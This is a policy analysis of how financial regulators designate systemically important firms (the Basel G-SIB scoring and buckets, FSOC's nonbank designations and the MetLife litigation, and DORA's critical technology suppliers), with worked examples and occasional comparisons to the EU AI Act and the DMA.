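The numerical thresholds in the AI Act and the DMA are fixed amounts, so more companies pass them as an industry grows. Bank regulators avoid this problem by comparing banks with one another. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international capital standards, calculates each large bank's share of all large banks' activity. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) uses the results for its yearly list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), so the list would stay the same if every bank doubled in size.

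The AI Act's comparison with the "most advanced models" is also relative, but it has no formula like the one used for the banking list. The Committee publishes the data that go into that formula.

### How the Committee scores a bank

The rules are in the Basel Committee's *SCO40 Global systemically important banks*. The Committee starts with a sample that stands in for the world's banking industry. It consists of the 75 largest banks by total exposures (roughly, everything the bank has lent, invested or promised), any other bank from the previous year's list, and any that national supervisors add. Each bank reports the same 13 indicators for its whole group. They fall into five categories, and each category counts for a fifth of the score:

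- Size, because other banks cannot quickly take over the business of a very large one.
- Cross-jurisdictional activity, because a failure is harder to manage when it involves several countries.
- Interconnectedness, meaning what the bank owes to other financial institutions and what they owe to it.
- Substitutability, meaning how hard it would be for customers to replace services such as payments and the safekeeping of securities.
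- Complexity, because a bank with many derivatives and hard-to-value assets takes longer to wind down.

For each indicator, the bank's score is its share of the sample total in basis points, or hundredths of a percent:

score = 10,000 × (bank's amount ÷ total for all banks in the sample)

A bank with 1% of the total therefore scores 100. The Committee averages the indicators within each category, giving half weight to some of the substitutability indicators, and then averages the five categories. It caps the substitutability score at 500 because it found in 2013 that this category was having a greater effect than intended on banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody. A bank that scores 130 or more overall is a G-SIB.

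The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would cause, not how likely the bank is to fail, so a cautious, well-run bank can have a very high score.

### One bank's score

Suppose Maple, an invented bank, reports the amounts in the table below. The sample totals are real figures, in billions of euros, for the end of 2024 from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* page.

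| Category | Indicator | Maple | Sample total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 1,260 | 112,282 | 112.2 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims | 400 | 26,525 | 150.8 |
| | Liabilities | 300 | 21,778 | 137.8 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system | 150 | 11,305 | 132.7 |
| | Liabilities within the financial system | 160 | 11,117 | 143.9 |
| | Securities outstanding | 250 | 20,204 | 123.7 |
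| Substitutability | Assets under custody | 1,500 | 227,864 | 65.8 |
| | Payments | 40,000 | 3,448,906 | 116.0 |
| | Underwriting (half weight) | 120 | 9,105 | 131.8 |
| | Trading volume (half weight) | 1% of the total | | 100.0 |
| Complexity | Derivatives traded outside exchanges (face value) | 14,000 | 715,872 | 195.6 |
| | Assets without a reliable market price | 12 | 756 | 158.7 |
| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | 70 | 4,445 | 157.5 |

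The category scores are 112.2 for size, 144.3 for cross-jurisdictional activity, 133.4 for interconnectedness, 99.2 for substitutability and 170.6 for complexity. The overall score is

(112.2 + 144.3 + 133.4 + 99.2 + 170.6) ÷ 5 ≈ 132.

Maple therefore narrowly qualifies for the list. Its size alone would not have put it there, but its derivatives and foreign business raise its score above the cutoff.

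Suppose that Maple's business stays the same for a year while its rivals grow enough to raise every total by 5%. Its score falls to 132 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 126, and it leaves the list. A 2% rise in the totals would have been enough. Similarly, a bank just below the cut-off could become a G-SIB because its rivals had shrunk. Exchange rates also affect scores, because the Committee converts every amount to euros. If the yen falls, Japanese banks' scores tend to fall and other banks' scores tend to rise.

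This is also happening between countries. Mok (2026), in *China overtakes US in aggregate bank systemic scores*, reported that the combined score of Chinese banks had passed that of US banks for the first time, as US scores for size and substitutability fell. A bank's score can fall without the bank shrinking if its rivals grow faster.

The Committee set the cut-off of 130 using data for the end of 2012. To hold 1.3% of total exposures, a bank needed about €860 billion at the end of 2013 and about €1,460 billion at the end of 2024. This amount adjusts automatically because the score is relative. Relative scoring also limits the length of the list, because the scores of all banks in the sample add up to at most about 10,000. No more than 76 banks could therefore reach 130, and far fewer do because the largest banks have such big shares.

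The method cannot detect a danger that grows at every bank at once. If every bank doubled its holdings of risky derivatives, the financial system would be more fragile, but no bank's score would change. Bank regulators can accept this because every bank, whether or not it is on the list, must already meet ordinary capital requirements that rise with its risks.

### Buckets, surcharges and the 2026 list

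The Committee also sorts G-SIBs by score into "buckets", and banks in higher buckets must hold more capital from shareholders, which absorbs losses before anyone else does. This surcharge is a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. If Maple's risk-weighted assets were €500 billion, its 1% surcharge would be €5 billion.

The FSB published its latest list on 25 November 2026. It has 29 banks, the same ones as in 2025, according to 凤凰网's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026):

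| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 banks, including Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley, MUFG and Wells Fargo |

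The empty top bucket is meant to discourage JPMorgan Chase and other banks from growing into it. If a bank reached it, the Committee would add another bucket with a higher surcharge.

Only two banks moved between surcharge levels in 2026. *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (Walker, 2026) reports that BNP Paribas's surcharge will rise to 2% and MUFG's will fall to 1%. Three banks moved in 2025, when Bank of America and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China went up and Deutsche Bank went down (FSB, 2025). In both years the FSB attributed the changes largely to the complexity indicators.

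Buckets limit the effect of mistakes near a boundary. If the Committee wrongly puts a bank in bucket 3 instead of bucket 2, the bank's capital surcharge is half a percentage point too high. Under the DMA and the AI Act, a firm or model is either in the regulated category or outside it. Joining the G-SIB list is still a large step, because every G-SIB has duties besides the surcharge. It must have enough equity and long-term debt to cover its losses if it fails, plan with regulators for an orderly failure, and meet higher supervisory standards for risk management.

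### Two years from data to duty

Surcharge increases take effect long after the date of the data used to set them. The 2025 list used data from 31 December 2024 for most banks. Officials checked the data from June to August 2025, the Basel Committee (2025) approved the results on 2 October, and the FSB published the list in November. According to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), any increase in a surcharge applies from 1 January 2027, two years after the date of the data.

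BNP Paribas should therefore have until January 2028 to meet the 2% surcharge. Decreases, such as MUFG's, apply immediately unless the national authority delays them. Under these rules, BNP Paribas would apparently never have to meet the higher surcharge if it returned to bucket 2 on the November 2027 list.

The delay is reasonable for banks because they may need to raise billions from shareholders or retain several years of profits, and their positions in the financial system change slowly. The same delay would be much harder to justify for AI developers, because a list based on two-year-old data could leave out the current leader.

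### Judgement and objections

Supervisors can override the formula by adding a bank that scores below 130 or by putting a bank in a different bucket from the one its score indicates. The Basel Committee allows this only in exceptional cases, which it expects to be rare. Supervisors must base their reasons on the damage the bank's failure would do worldwide and support them with evidence that others can check. A major restructuring might qualify, for example, because last year's figures would no longer describe the bank accurately.

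The process has five steps:

1. Supervisors collect the data and their own comments on each bank.
2. The Committee calculates the scores and buckets mechanically.
3. The bank's home supervisor, or an authority in a country where it operates, can propose a change.
4. The Committee makes recommendations to the FSB.
5. The FSB and national authorities make the final decision in consultation with the Committee.

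A home supervisor must meet a higher standard of proof to lower its own bank's surcharge than to raise it, while a foreign authority must meet a higher standard to raise it than to lower it. This guards against authorities protecting a national champion or burdening a foreign competitor. The European Commission has no such rule for models under Annex XIII, although it could be suspected of the same bias when it compares European developers with American and Chinese ones.

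The rules do not require the Committee to publish the number of these overrides. An outsider can look for them by comparing a bank's published score with its bucket, but might not learn the reasons for them.

The Basel rules give a listed bank no hearing, rebuttal or appeal. It can correct its data during the summer review or try to persuade its home supervisor to propose a change. To go to court, it has to sue the national authority that imposes the surcharge, because the FSB's list has no legal force of its own. The lack of a rebuttal procedure is less harsh than it would be under the DMA, where ByteDance could dispute whether TikTok was an "important gateway". Maple's 1.5% share is calculated by dividing 400 by 26,525, which leaves it little to dispute.

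The United States applies the same formula as the international list, but through a self-executing definition that does not depend on the list. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the federal rule, a bank holding company must calculate its own score by 31 December each year, and it is a G-SIB if the score is 130 or more.

US banks must also calculate a second score, which can produce a higher surcharge. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reports that six of them face higher surcharges under US rules than under the Basel method. The Federal Reserve has proposed changes that could narrow the gap, and by 1 December it was preparing to finalize them, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

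A bank that cannot dispute its score can still object to the formula. The US method includes a bank's short-term borrowing from other institutions, divided by its risk-weighted assets. The Federal Reserve proposed to stop dividing by risk-weighted assets. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns about this change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it. The division helps banks with a lot of risk-weighted assets, so large banks have reason to disagree about removing it. Relative scoring gives them a further reason, because a change that lowers one bank's share raises the share of others.

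### Shrinking at the end of the year

Most indicators are measured on the last day of the bank's financial year, so a bank can lower its score by shrinking for a few days around that date. Maple could cut its derivatives by 20% in the last week of December, for instance by cancelling contracts that offset each other. Their face value would fall from €14,000 billion to €11,200 billion, and Maple's score would fall from 132 to 129. Maple would avoid the surcharge and every other duty of a G-SIB, even though it had been above the cut-off for the other 51 weeks of the year.

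Regulators call this window dressing. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* describes banks making sizeable adjustments around the end of the year, particularly in derivatives. Basel Committee researchers attributed about half of the year-end contraction they observed to window dressing by G-SIBs.

That estimate is more informative than the size of the contraction itself, since banks have reasons other than the surcharge to shrink in December. Customers trade less over the holidays, and companies of all kinds like to show investors tidy accounts. Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* notes that the extent of window dressing was long unclear, partly because most banks' financial years end at the same time.

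A convincing study must separate the two explanations. Researchers could compare G-SIBs with large banks that have no surcharge to avoid, or banks near a bucket boundary with banks well inside a bucket. Differences in reporting dates also help, because Canadian banks report for the end of October and Japanese banks for the end of March. If the surcharge is the cause, Canadian banks should shrink in October.

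Window dressing lets a few banks hold too little capital, and it can also disrupt markets. When several of the largest banks withdraw from a market in the same week, their customers may find it harder to borrow or to insure themselves against price changes. A-Team Insight reports that the Committee cited both weaker rules and disrupted markets when it agreed to consult on a remedy.

The Committee considered replacing the single figure with an average of month-end, quarter-end or daily figures, and preferred daily ones. Maple shows why. If it shrinks only in the last week of December, the options produce these results:

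| What Maple reports | Derivatives (€ billion) | Score | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end figure | 11,200 | 129 | No |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 13,300 | 131 | Yes |
| Average of twelve month-ends | 13,767 | 132 | Yes |
| Daily average | 13,946 | 132 | Yes |

Any average would defeat this manoeuvre, but Maple could respond to a quarter-end average by shrinking four times a year, which would bring its score back to 129. With a daily average, it would have to be smaller for most of the year, which would actually reduce the risk it poses. However, banks would have to produce figures every day that they may now compile only a few times a year.

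The Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against window dressing on 16 October, together with a consultation on the whole scoring method. Another possible change would reduce the number of banks that publish their indicators. Banks with exposures above €200 billion must now publish them even if they are outside the sample, which lets the public see which banks are approaching it. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, calculated that raising the threshold to €350 billion would cut the number of these banks outside the sample by 60%.

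### The list of insurers

The FSB used to keep a similar list for insurance companies. It first published the list in July 2013, naming nine global systemically important insurers, and last updated it in 2016. It suspended the list at the beginning of 2020 and ended it in December 2022.

The method for ranking banks worked less well for insurers. Depositors can demand their money back in a day, so a bank can fail suddenly. Most insurance policyholders can't collect until they have a claim, so an insurer usually fails more slowly. The greater danger may be that many insurers do the same thing at once, such as selling the same bonds in a falling market. This can do damage even if none of them is very large, so a list of the nine most important insurers would miss most of the risk.

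The International Association of Insurance Supervisors therefore introduced the Holistic Framework. Supervisors still collect data on individual large insurers, but they also monitor activities and risks across the whole sector and can act on a risky activity wherever they find it. US regulators similarly shifted their focus towards activities when dealing with nonbank financial companies.

Regulators still name insurers for some purposes. The FSB's *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025) links to an announcement in which the FSB affirmed its use of the Holistic Framework and updated a list of insurers that must plan for their own failure. Such a plan has to be specific to one company, so somebody must decide which companies need one. By contrast, a regulator can limit a risky investment for all insurers without naming any of them.

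The same distinction could apply to AI. Protecting a model from theft is a duty for the company that holds it. A rule about using AI agents in hospitals could cover every hospital and supplier, whether or not the developer is on a list.

### What a relative score for AI developers would need

The Basel score works because about 80 banks report the same 13 quantities, in the same currency and by common definitions, and national authorities check the figures. AI developers have no comparable reporting system. The EU's rules on training computation are the nearest equivalent, but they allow an error of 30%. If developers were scored relative to one another, an error in one company's figure would affect the other companies' scores too. The Basel Committee points out that a correction to one bank's data changes the score of every bank in the sample.

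The reporting group would also have to include developers that are not on the list and developers in other countries. Suppose five developers use 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 units of computation in a year, and a regulator lists every developer with at least 15% of the total. Three developers are on the list. If the largest is in another country and refuses to report, the reported total falls from 100 to 60. The two smallest now appear to have about 17% each, so the regulator lists them but omits the largest.

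Another obstacle is that many AI developers do not disclose how much computation they use. Banks can work out their own scores because the Committee publishes the totals and each bank's indicators. A regulator could keep each developer's figures confidential and publish only the totals, but there are so few developers that a large one could subtract its own figure from the total and make a good guess at its main rival's.

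Even with perfect data, only some of the relevant quantities can be turned into useful shares. Computation, users and business customers add up across companies, so a regulator can calculate that one developer has 30% of the total. This doesn't work for dangerous abilities. If ten developers each had a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, each would have a 10% share, but every model would be as dangerous as if it were the only one. A relative score could show how much hospitals and banks depend on each developer compared with the others, but the regulator would have to test each model against a fixed standard to find those that could help make a weapon.

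## Designation by a council's vote after a hearing: US nonbank financial companies

The Basel formula leaves a bank little to dispute, but the United States uses no score to designate large financial companies other than banks. Instead, a council of regulators votes on each company after hearing its objections. Congress created this power in section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the 2008 crisis, in which trouble at the insurer AIG and the investment firms Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers spread through the financial system or led to government rescues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *After Prudential, Are There Any Systemically Important Nonbanks?*, no regulator was generally in a position to supervise the safety of these groups effectively as a whole.

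The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) designated four companies in 2013 and 2014. By October 2018 none of the four was still designated, and the council has not designated any company since.

### What section 113 requires

The U.S. Code's *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies* (2011), which contains section 113, gives two grounds for designation. One is that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability. The other is that the company's activities could threaten it because of their nature, scale, concentration or connections with other firms, even if the company is healthy. Because the statute uses the word "could", on its face it does not require FSOC to show that distress is likely. All four designations rested on the distress ground.

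FSOC can designate only companies that are primarily engaged in financial activities, so it could not designate an AI developer, even if many banks relied on the developer's models. If a company organises itself to evade the law, FSOC can designate just the company's financial activities, but it must report its reasons to Congress.

FSOC must consider ten factors and may add any other that relates to risk. Four concern how fragile the company is: its leverage (how much it has borrowed compared with its own capital), its off-balance-sheet exposures, its assets, and its liabilities, especially short-term funding. Three concern how much others depend on it: its dealings with other large financial companies, its importance as a source of credit and liquidity, and its importance to low-income, minority or underserved communities. The other three are the nature and scale of its activities, how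 far it manages other people's assets instead of owning them, and how closely other agencies already regulate it. None of the factors has a set weight. The factor on existing regulation gives a well-supervised company an argument against designation, and Annex XIII of the AI Act has no counterpart to it.

FSOC can designate a company only if at least two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the Treasury secretary, vote to do so. Members cannot delegate this vote to staff. The council has ten voting seats, so designation takes seven votes when all are filled and six when one is vacant. Any four members, or the secretary alone, can therefore block a designation. Releasing a company takes the same majority, so four members or the secretary can also keep it designated.

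### Notice, hearing and court

FSOC must first send the company written notice of the proposed designation and explain its reasons. The company has 30 days to request a hearing, which must take place within 30 days of the request. It can submit written material, but it can speak only if FSOC agrees. FSOC then has 60 days to give a final decision with reasons. If the company does not request a hearing, FSOC must decide within 10 days after the request period ends. Before any final decision, FSOC must consult the company's main financial regulator, if it has one.

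FSOC can waive or shorten this procedure in an emergency. Two-thirds of the voting members, again including the secretary, must find a waiver "necessary or appropriate" to prevent or reduce a threat that the company poses to financial stability. If the company is foreign, FSOC must consult the company's home supervisor. FSOC must notify any company of the waiver within 24 hours, and the company can then request a hearing to contest it.

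Suppose that FSOC acts against Poplar, an invented finance company, on 1 March 2027. If everyone uses all the time available, the two procedures run as follows:

| Step | Ordinary procedure | Emergency waiver |
|---|---|---|
| FSOC notifies Poplar | 1 March | 2 March |
| Poplar requests a hearing | 31 March | 12 March |
| FSOC holds the hearing | 30 April | 27 March |
| FSOC gives its final decision | 29 June | 26 April |
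| Poplar sues | 29 July | 26 May |

The emergency procedure is about two months shorter, but its main advantage is that FSOC can put Poplar under supervision on 1 March and hear its objections afterwards, whereas under the ordinary procedure supervision cannot begin until the final decision. "Necessary or appropriate" is not a demanding test, so the main restraint on the emergency power is the number of votes required. FSOC gave advance notice in all four of its cases and did not use the emergency procedure.

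A designated company has 30 days to sue in the federal district court for its head office's district or the one in Washington, D.C. The court can consider only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". The judge asks whether FSOC considered what it had to and explained its decision rationally, and does not decide afresh whether the company is dangerous. The court must either dismiss the case or order FSOC to withdraw the designation. Under section 113, suing does not automatically suspend the designation.

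FSOC must re-evaluate every designation at least once a year, three times as often as the Commission must review a gatekeeper. In July 2014, for example, FSOC reviewed and kept its designations of AIG and GE Capital, General Electric's finance arm, according to Insurance Journal's *AIG, GE Capital Systemic Risk Designations Renewed* (2014).

A designated company's duties take effect slowly. The company must register with the Federal Reserve within 180 days, and the Federal Reserve then has to write standards that suit it. The Federal Reserve took two years to do this for GE Capital and never finished capital rules for the insurers.

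### Four companies, from screening to release

Under its original guidance, FSOC assessed nonbank financial companies in three stages, according to a 2014 audit by the GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. It first identified any company that had at least $50 billion in assets and passed one of five further thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. Passing these thresholds created no presumption that the company was dangerous. Officials then studied public and regulatory information about the company before asking it for its own data.

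On 3 June 2013 FSOC sent notices of proposed designation to AIG, GE Capital and the insurer Prudential. It did not name the companies publicly, but Carrier Management (2013) reported that all three confirmed receiving a notice. MetLife, another insurer, received one in 2014.

| Company | Notice | Hearing | Designation | End of the designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | June 2013 | Not requested | July 2013 | Autumn 2017, by FSOC |
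| GE Capital | June 2013 | Not requested | July 2013 | June 2016, by FSOC |
| Prudential | June 2013 | Held | September 2013 | October 2018, by FSOC |
| MetLife | September 2014 | Held | December 2014 | March 2016, by a court |

AIG and GE Capital did not contest their designations. Prudential and MetLife did, and the main dispute was how a life insurer might damage the financial system. FSOC feared that if one of them got into trouble, many customers would surrender their policies for cash, and the insurer would spread its losses by selling bonds quickly. The companies replied that such a run was implausible because customers who surrender a policy often pay fees and taxes and lose their cover, and because insurers and state regulators can delay payments. FSOC's independent insurance expert agreed with the companies and voted against both designations, but the other members had more than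 enough votes to approve them.

MetLife also objected that FSOC had assumed the company would be in distress without asking how likely that was, and had ignored what designation would cost. The company sued in January 2015, and Judge Rosemary Collyer struck down the designation in March 2016. She ruled that FSOC had to assess how vulnerable MetLife was to distress, because it had promised to do so in its 2012 guidance, or else explain why it had changed its approach. FSOC also had to show, rather than assume, that the losses from MetLife's distress could be large enough to damage the economy. Finally, it had to consider the cost of designation to MetLife, although section 113 does not list cost as a factor.

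MetLife had already been under designation for 15 months when it won. FSOC appealed, and the appeal was still pending in December 2017 (Sykes, 2017), but it ended in January 2018 at the request of both sides. No higher court has reviewed the ruling, so other judges are free to disagree with it, particularly on cost.

GE Capital's release was the most straightforward. FSOC had worried about its heavy use of short-term borrowing, which lenders can refuse to renew in a crisis, and about its links to other large firms. EY (2017) reports that GE Capital sold most of its financial and depository assets before FSOC released it. Its total assets fell by more than half, it moved away from short-term funding, and it gave up its US banks and its lending to American consumers and small businesses. In a U.S. Treasury announcement, Secretary Jacob Lew said the release proved designation was a "two-way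 process".

The AIG decision was harder to interpret. AIG had also shrunk and sold businesses in which it was dominant. But Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017) points out that FSOC had re-examined why customers might surrender their policies, and now concluded that a forced sale of AIG's assets was unlikely to disrupt markets. Fear of a run had been critical to the designations of all three insurers, so when FSOC changed its view of that risk, the case against Prudential became much weaker, even though Prudential had not shrunk as GE Capital had. According to Braun (2021), FSOC released Prudential after the Treasury had indicated that it would change the designation process.

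FSOC may have released Prudential to correct a mistaken designation, or because its new members were less willing to use the power. It is hard to tell which, because the arguments about policyholders had been available since 2013 and FSOC's membership had changed.

### Guidance from 2012 to 2026

FSOC's guidance sets out how it expects to use section 113. It is not a binding rule, but the MetLife case showed that FSOC can lose in court by departing from it without an explanation. FSOC accepts this in its latest proposal, which it published in the Federal Register (2026). The proposal would return to most of the 2019 guidance, which FSOC had replaced in 2023:

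| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must FSOC try regulating activities first? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must the benefits of designation justify its costs? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does FSOC assess the likelihood of distress? | It assessed vulnerability on paper, but assumed distress in MetLife's case | Yes | No | Yes |
| What harm counts as a threat? | Significant damage to the economy | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the economy |
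| Is there an off-ramp before designation? | No formal one | The company hears FSOC's concerns and can act on them | As in 2019 | FSOC also identifies remedies, and expects them within 180 days |

FSOC voted unanimously on 25 March 2026 to publish the proposal, according to MLex's *US FSOC votes to publish guidance on nonbank designations* (2026), and took comments until 14 May. In July it was still working towards a final version (U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026)). An account of its next meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), mentions votes on the budget and the minutes but none on the guidance. FSOC did not appear to have adopted a final version by early December, so the 2023 guidance still applies. JD Supra reported that the vote for the 2023 guidance was also unanimous. FSOC's members changed between the two votes, and most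 of them sit on it because a president appointed them to run an agency.

Under the proposed activities-first approach, FSOC would first look for risky products or practices across the financial system. It would ask what shock could set off the danger, how it would spread, how it would affect the financial system, and whether it could significantly damage the economy. It would then work with the agencies that already regulate the activity, and would consider designating a company only if their response was inadequate. The proposal also treats obstacles to economic growth, which may include burdensome regulation, as a potential source of financial instability. A company could use this to argue that designating it would itself create a risk.

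The cost-benefit test would be difficult to apply because FSOC would have to weigh the cost of rules that do not exist yet. The Federal Reserve writes a company's standards only after FSOC has designated it. For a company that resembles a bank, FSOC suggests using the rules for banks with at least $250 billion in assets as a stand-in, but it has no stand-in for an insurer or an asset manager.

The benefits are even harder to estimate. Suppose that a company's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, that designation would halve the chance of failure, and that designation would cost the company and its customers $1 billion a year. If the chance of failure is 1% a year, designation prevents an expected loss of

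0.5 × 1% × $500 billion = $2.5 billion a year,

which justifies the cost. If the chance is 0.1%, the benefit is $250 million and FSOC should leave the company alone. The decision therefore depends on telling a risk of one in a hundred from one of one in a thousand, for a company that may never have come close to failing. The company's economists could defend the lower figure, and it would be hard to prove them wrong. An authority that had to estimate the chance of a first catastrophe from an AI model would face the same problem with even less data.

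FSOC has tried to make the test easier to meet. It would assess the company as if in a period of general financial stress, would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely, and could rely on qualitative evidence if it explained why it had no numbers. These allowances are sensible, but a judge would still decide whether the explanation was good enough, and FSOC lost that argument in the MetLife case.

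### The off-ramp

"Off-ramp" originally meant a way for designated companies to leave the list. The Treasury recommended a clear one in November 2017, according to National Law Review's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Rescinds Last Nonbank SIFI Designation*. The 2026 proposal adds a more formal off-ramp before designation. After a preliminary review, FSOC would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to address the threat, and would generally expect them to act within 180 days.

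Letting a company avoid designation by making changes early has advantages. GE Capital was designated for nearly three years, and if it had sold the same businesses beforehand, the Federal Reserve would not have needed to write rules for it. Telling a company early exactly what worries the regulator also gives it a better chance to correct mistakes than a hearing held after officials have drafted their decision.

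The drawback is delay, since the 180 days and the 120 days of the ordinary hearing procedure total 300, before counting the activities review and FSOC's in-depth study of the company. The proposal keeps FSOC's emergency power, which it could use if the danger grew in the meantime. But a company on the off-ramp does not come under Federal Reserve supervision, so FSOC may find it hard to check whether the improvements last. Such changes can be temporary, as banks that shrink for the last week of December have shown.

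### Activities or firms

The best argument for regulating activities first is that designation covers one company but not its competitors. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) describes the concern that undesignated companies could keep selling the same products without the extra costs. Customers might then move to those companies, taking the risk with them. A rule on the activity would apply to every company that engages in it. It would also cover practices that are dangerous only because many medium-sized firms follow them, which was one reason international regulators gave up their list of insurers. FSOC's member agencies also usually know more about the products they regulate than a council that meets a few times a year.

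Opponents reply that FSOC has no power to regulate activities. It can recommend stricter rules to an agency, but the agency may refuse. If no agency regulates the activity, FSOC can only ask Congress to legislate. Marcus Stanley of the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform therefore called the approach "an excuse for doing nothing" in Financial Advisor's *Once Feared on Wall Street, Dodd-Frank's Watchdog Is in Retreat*. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, which two other groups joined, opposes the 2026 proposal because it would make dangerous companies harder to designate. FSOC itself says the proposal's main drawback is that it may delay action against a threat that designation would address more effectively.

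Stanley's objection is strongest for a company that falls in a gap between regulators' authority, the kind Congress had in mind in 2010. The 2019 guidance gave an activity outside every agency's authority as an example of when designation might still be appropriate. But FSOC would first have to establish that no agency could deal with the problem, and agencies rarely volunteer that they lack authority.

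The power went unused. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of federal inspectors general, found that FSOC's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required it to meet every quarter. FSOC explained that it had not selected any company for designation and that other committees had continued to monitor risks. The inspectors found no failure to carry out section 113 and suggested that FSOC change the charter so that the committee has to meet only when a company is under in-depth review.

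It is less clear that the activities-first policy caused the lack of designations. FSOC made its last designation in December 2014, five years before it adopted the policy, and it designated no companies after dropping the policy in November 2023. Its defeat in the MetLife case and the change of administration in 2017 probably explain much of the earlier gap.

The period after November 2023 was not much of a test either, because the administration changed again only 14 months later. FSOC had taken 17 months to designate MetLife after the company entered the last stage of review in July 2013. At that speed, it could not have finished a case under the 2023 guidance before its leadership changed. The old policy's main effect may have been indirect, because FSOC took almost three years of the Biden administration to replace it.

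Some evidence also supports the activities approach. In 2014 FSOC shifted its review of large asset managers to industry-wide products and activities, long before this became its general policy. Financial Advisor attributes BlackRock and Pimco's escape from designation to lobbying. But in 2016 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has a seat on FSOC, adopted stricter rules on how mutual funds prepare for withdrawals. Those rules covered far more funds than two designations would have, though the SEC already had the authority to make them.

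There may have been no company that met the standard, so the absence of designations does not by itself prove that the council wrongly left one out. The evidence that naming a company can work comes mainly from GE Capital. General Electric had other reasons to sell its finance business, including investors who preferred to own a manufacturer, but it said publicly that leaving the list was one of its aims. A rule on short-term borrowing might have made GE Capital safer, but it would not have given the company the same reason to shrink.

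## Financial regulators' list of critical technology suppliers

FSOC can designate only financial companies, yet banks and insurers run much of their business on technology they rent from other firms. A fault at one cloud provider can interrupt payments at many banks at once. Supervisors could tell each bank to manage its suppliers better, but traditionally had little direct power over a supplier that many banks used.

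The EU gave its financial supervisors that power in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Three EU agencies jointly designate the technology suppliers that are critical to the financial sector. The European Banking Authority (EBA) covers banks, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) covers insurers and pension funds, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) covers financial markets.

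### Finding suppliers through their customers

The EU's DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for information and communication technology services. The register must separate contracts that support "critical or important functions" from the rest, so a bank would list its payment system apart from its meeting-room booking software. Firms report on their contracts to national supervisors at least once a year. The Oversight Forum, a committee of supervisors, uses these reports to identify the suppliers the sector depends on and recommends candidates for designation to the three authorities.

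Article 31 sets four criteria, and the authorities must base a designation on all of them:

- how badly a large-scale failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, given the number of its financial customers and their total assets;
- how important those customers are, including how many are systemically important banks;
- how far financial firms rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, whether directly or through subcontractors;
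- how hard it would be to replace the supplier, given the alternatives and the cost and risk of moving data and work elsewhere.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024) turns these criteria into a two-step assessment. The first step is a numerical screen, in which the authorities calculate what share of the firms in each category, such as banks or insurers, uses the supplier for critical or important functions, and what share of the category's assets those firms hold. Other indicators cover how important these customers are and how easily they could switch suppliers. If a supplier meets every test in this screen, the authorities then judge how its failure would spread, how essential its services are, and what moving to another supplier would involve.

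When the authorities consulted on the tests in 2023, several respondents thought that thresholds such as 10% were too low and would produce a long list. Suppose the cut-off is 10% for both shares, and a country has 200 banks with total assets of €20 trillion. Three invented suppliers would fare as follows:

| Supplier | Banks that use it for critical functions | Share of banks | Share of assets | Passes both tests? |
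|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan | 60 small banks with €0.8 trillion | 30% | 4% | No |
| Spruce | 8 very large banks with €9 trillion | 4% | 45% | No |
| Willow | 30 banks of all sizes with €7 trillion | 15% | 35% | Yes |

Leaving out Rowan may be sensible, since its customers hold little of the country's money. Leaving out Spruce is harder to defend, because a fault there could disrupt banks that hold almost half of all assets. Requiring a supplier to pass every test keeps the list short but makes omissions like Spruce's more likely.

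The authorities assess a corporate group as a whole, so a supplier cannot avoid designation by splitting its contracts among subsidiaries. They can also designate a subcontractor that has no direct contract with any bank. The exemptions include suppliers that serve only their own group and those that work in a single member state for firms active only there.

### Notice and objection

When the authorities assess a supplier as critical, they notify it, and the supplier has six weeks to reply with a reasoned statement. The authorities must consider the statement and can ask for more information before they decide.

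A supplier that passes the numerical screen is not presumed to be critical so, unlike ByteDance, it does not have to prove that it is an exception. It can submit "any relevant information". It is also guaranteed a set period in which to reply, whereas a developer that receives a draft decision under the AI Act is not.

When the authorities designate a supplier, they tell it when oversight will begin, which must be within a month. As under the DMA, the supplier makes its objection before it has any duties. The supplier must tell its financial customers about the designation.

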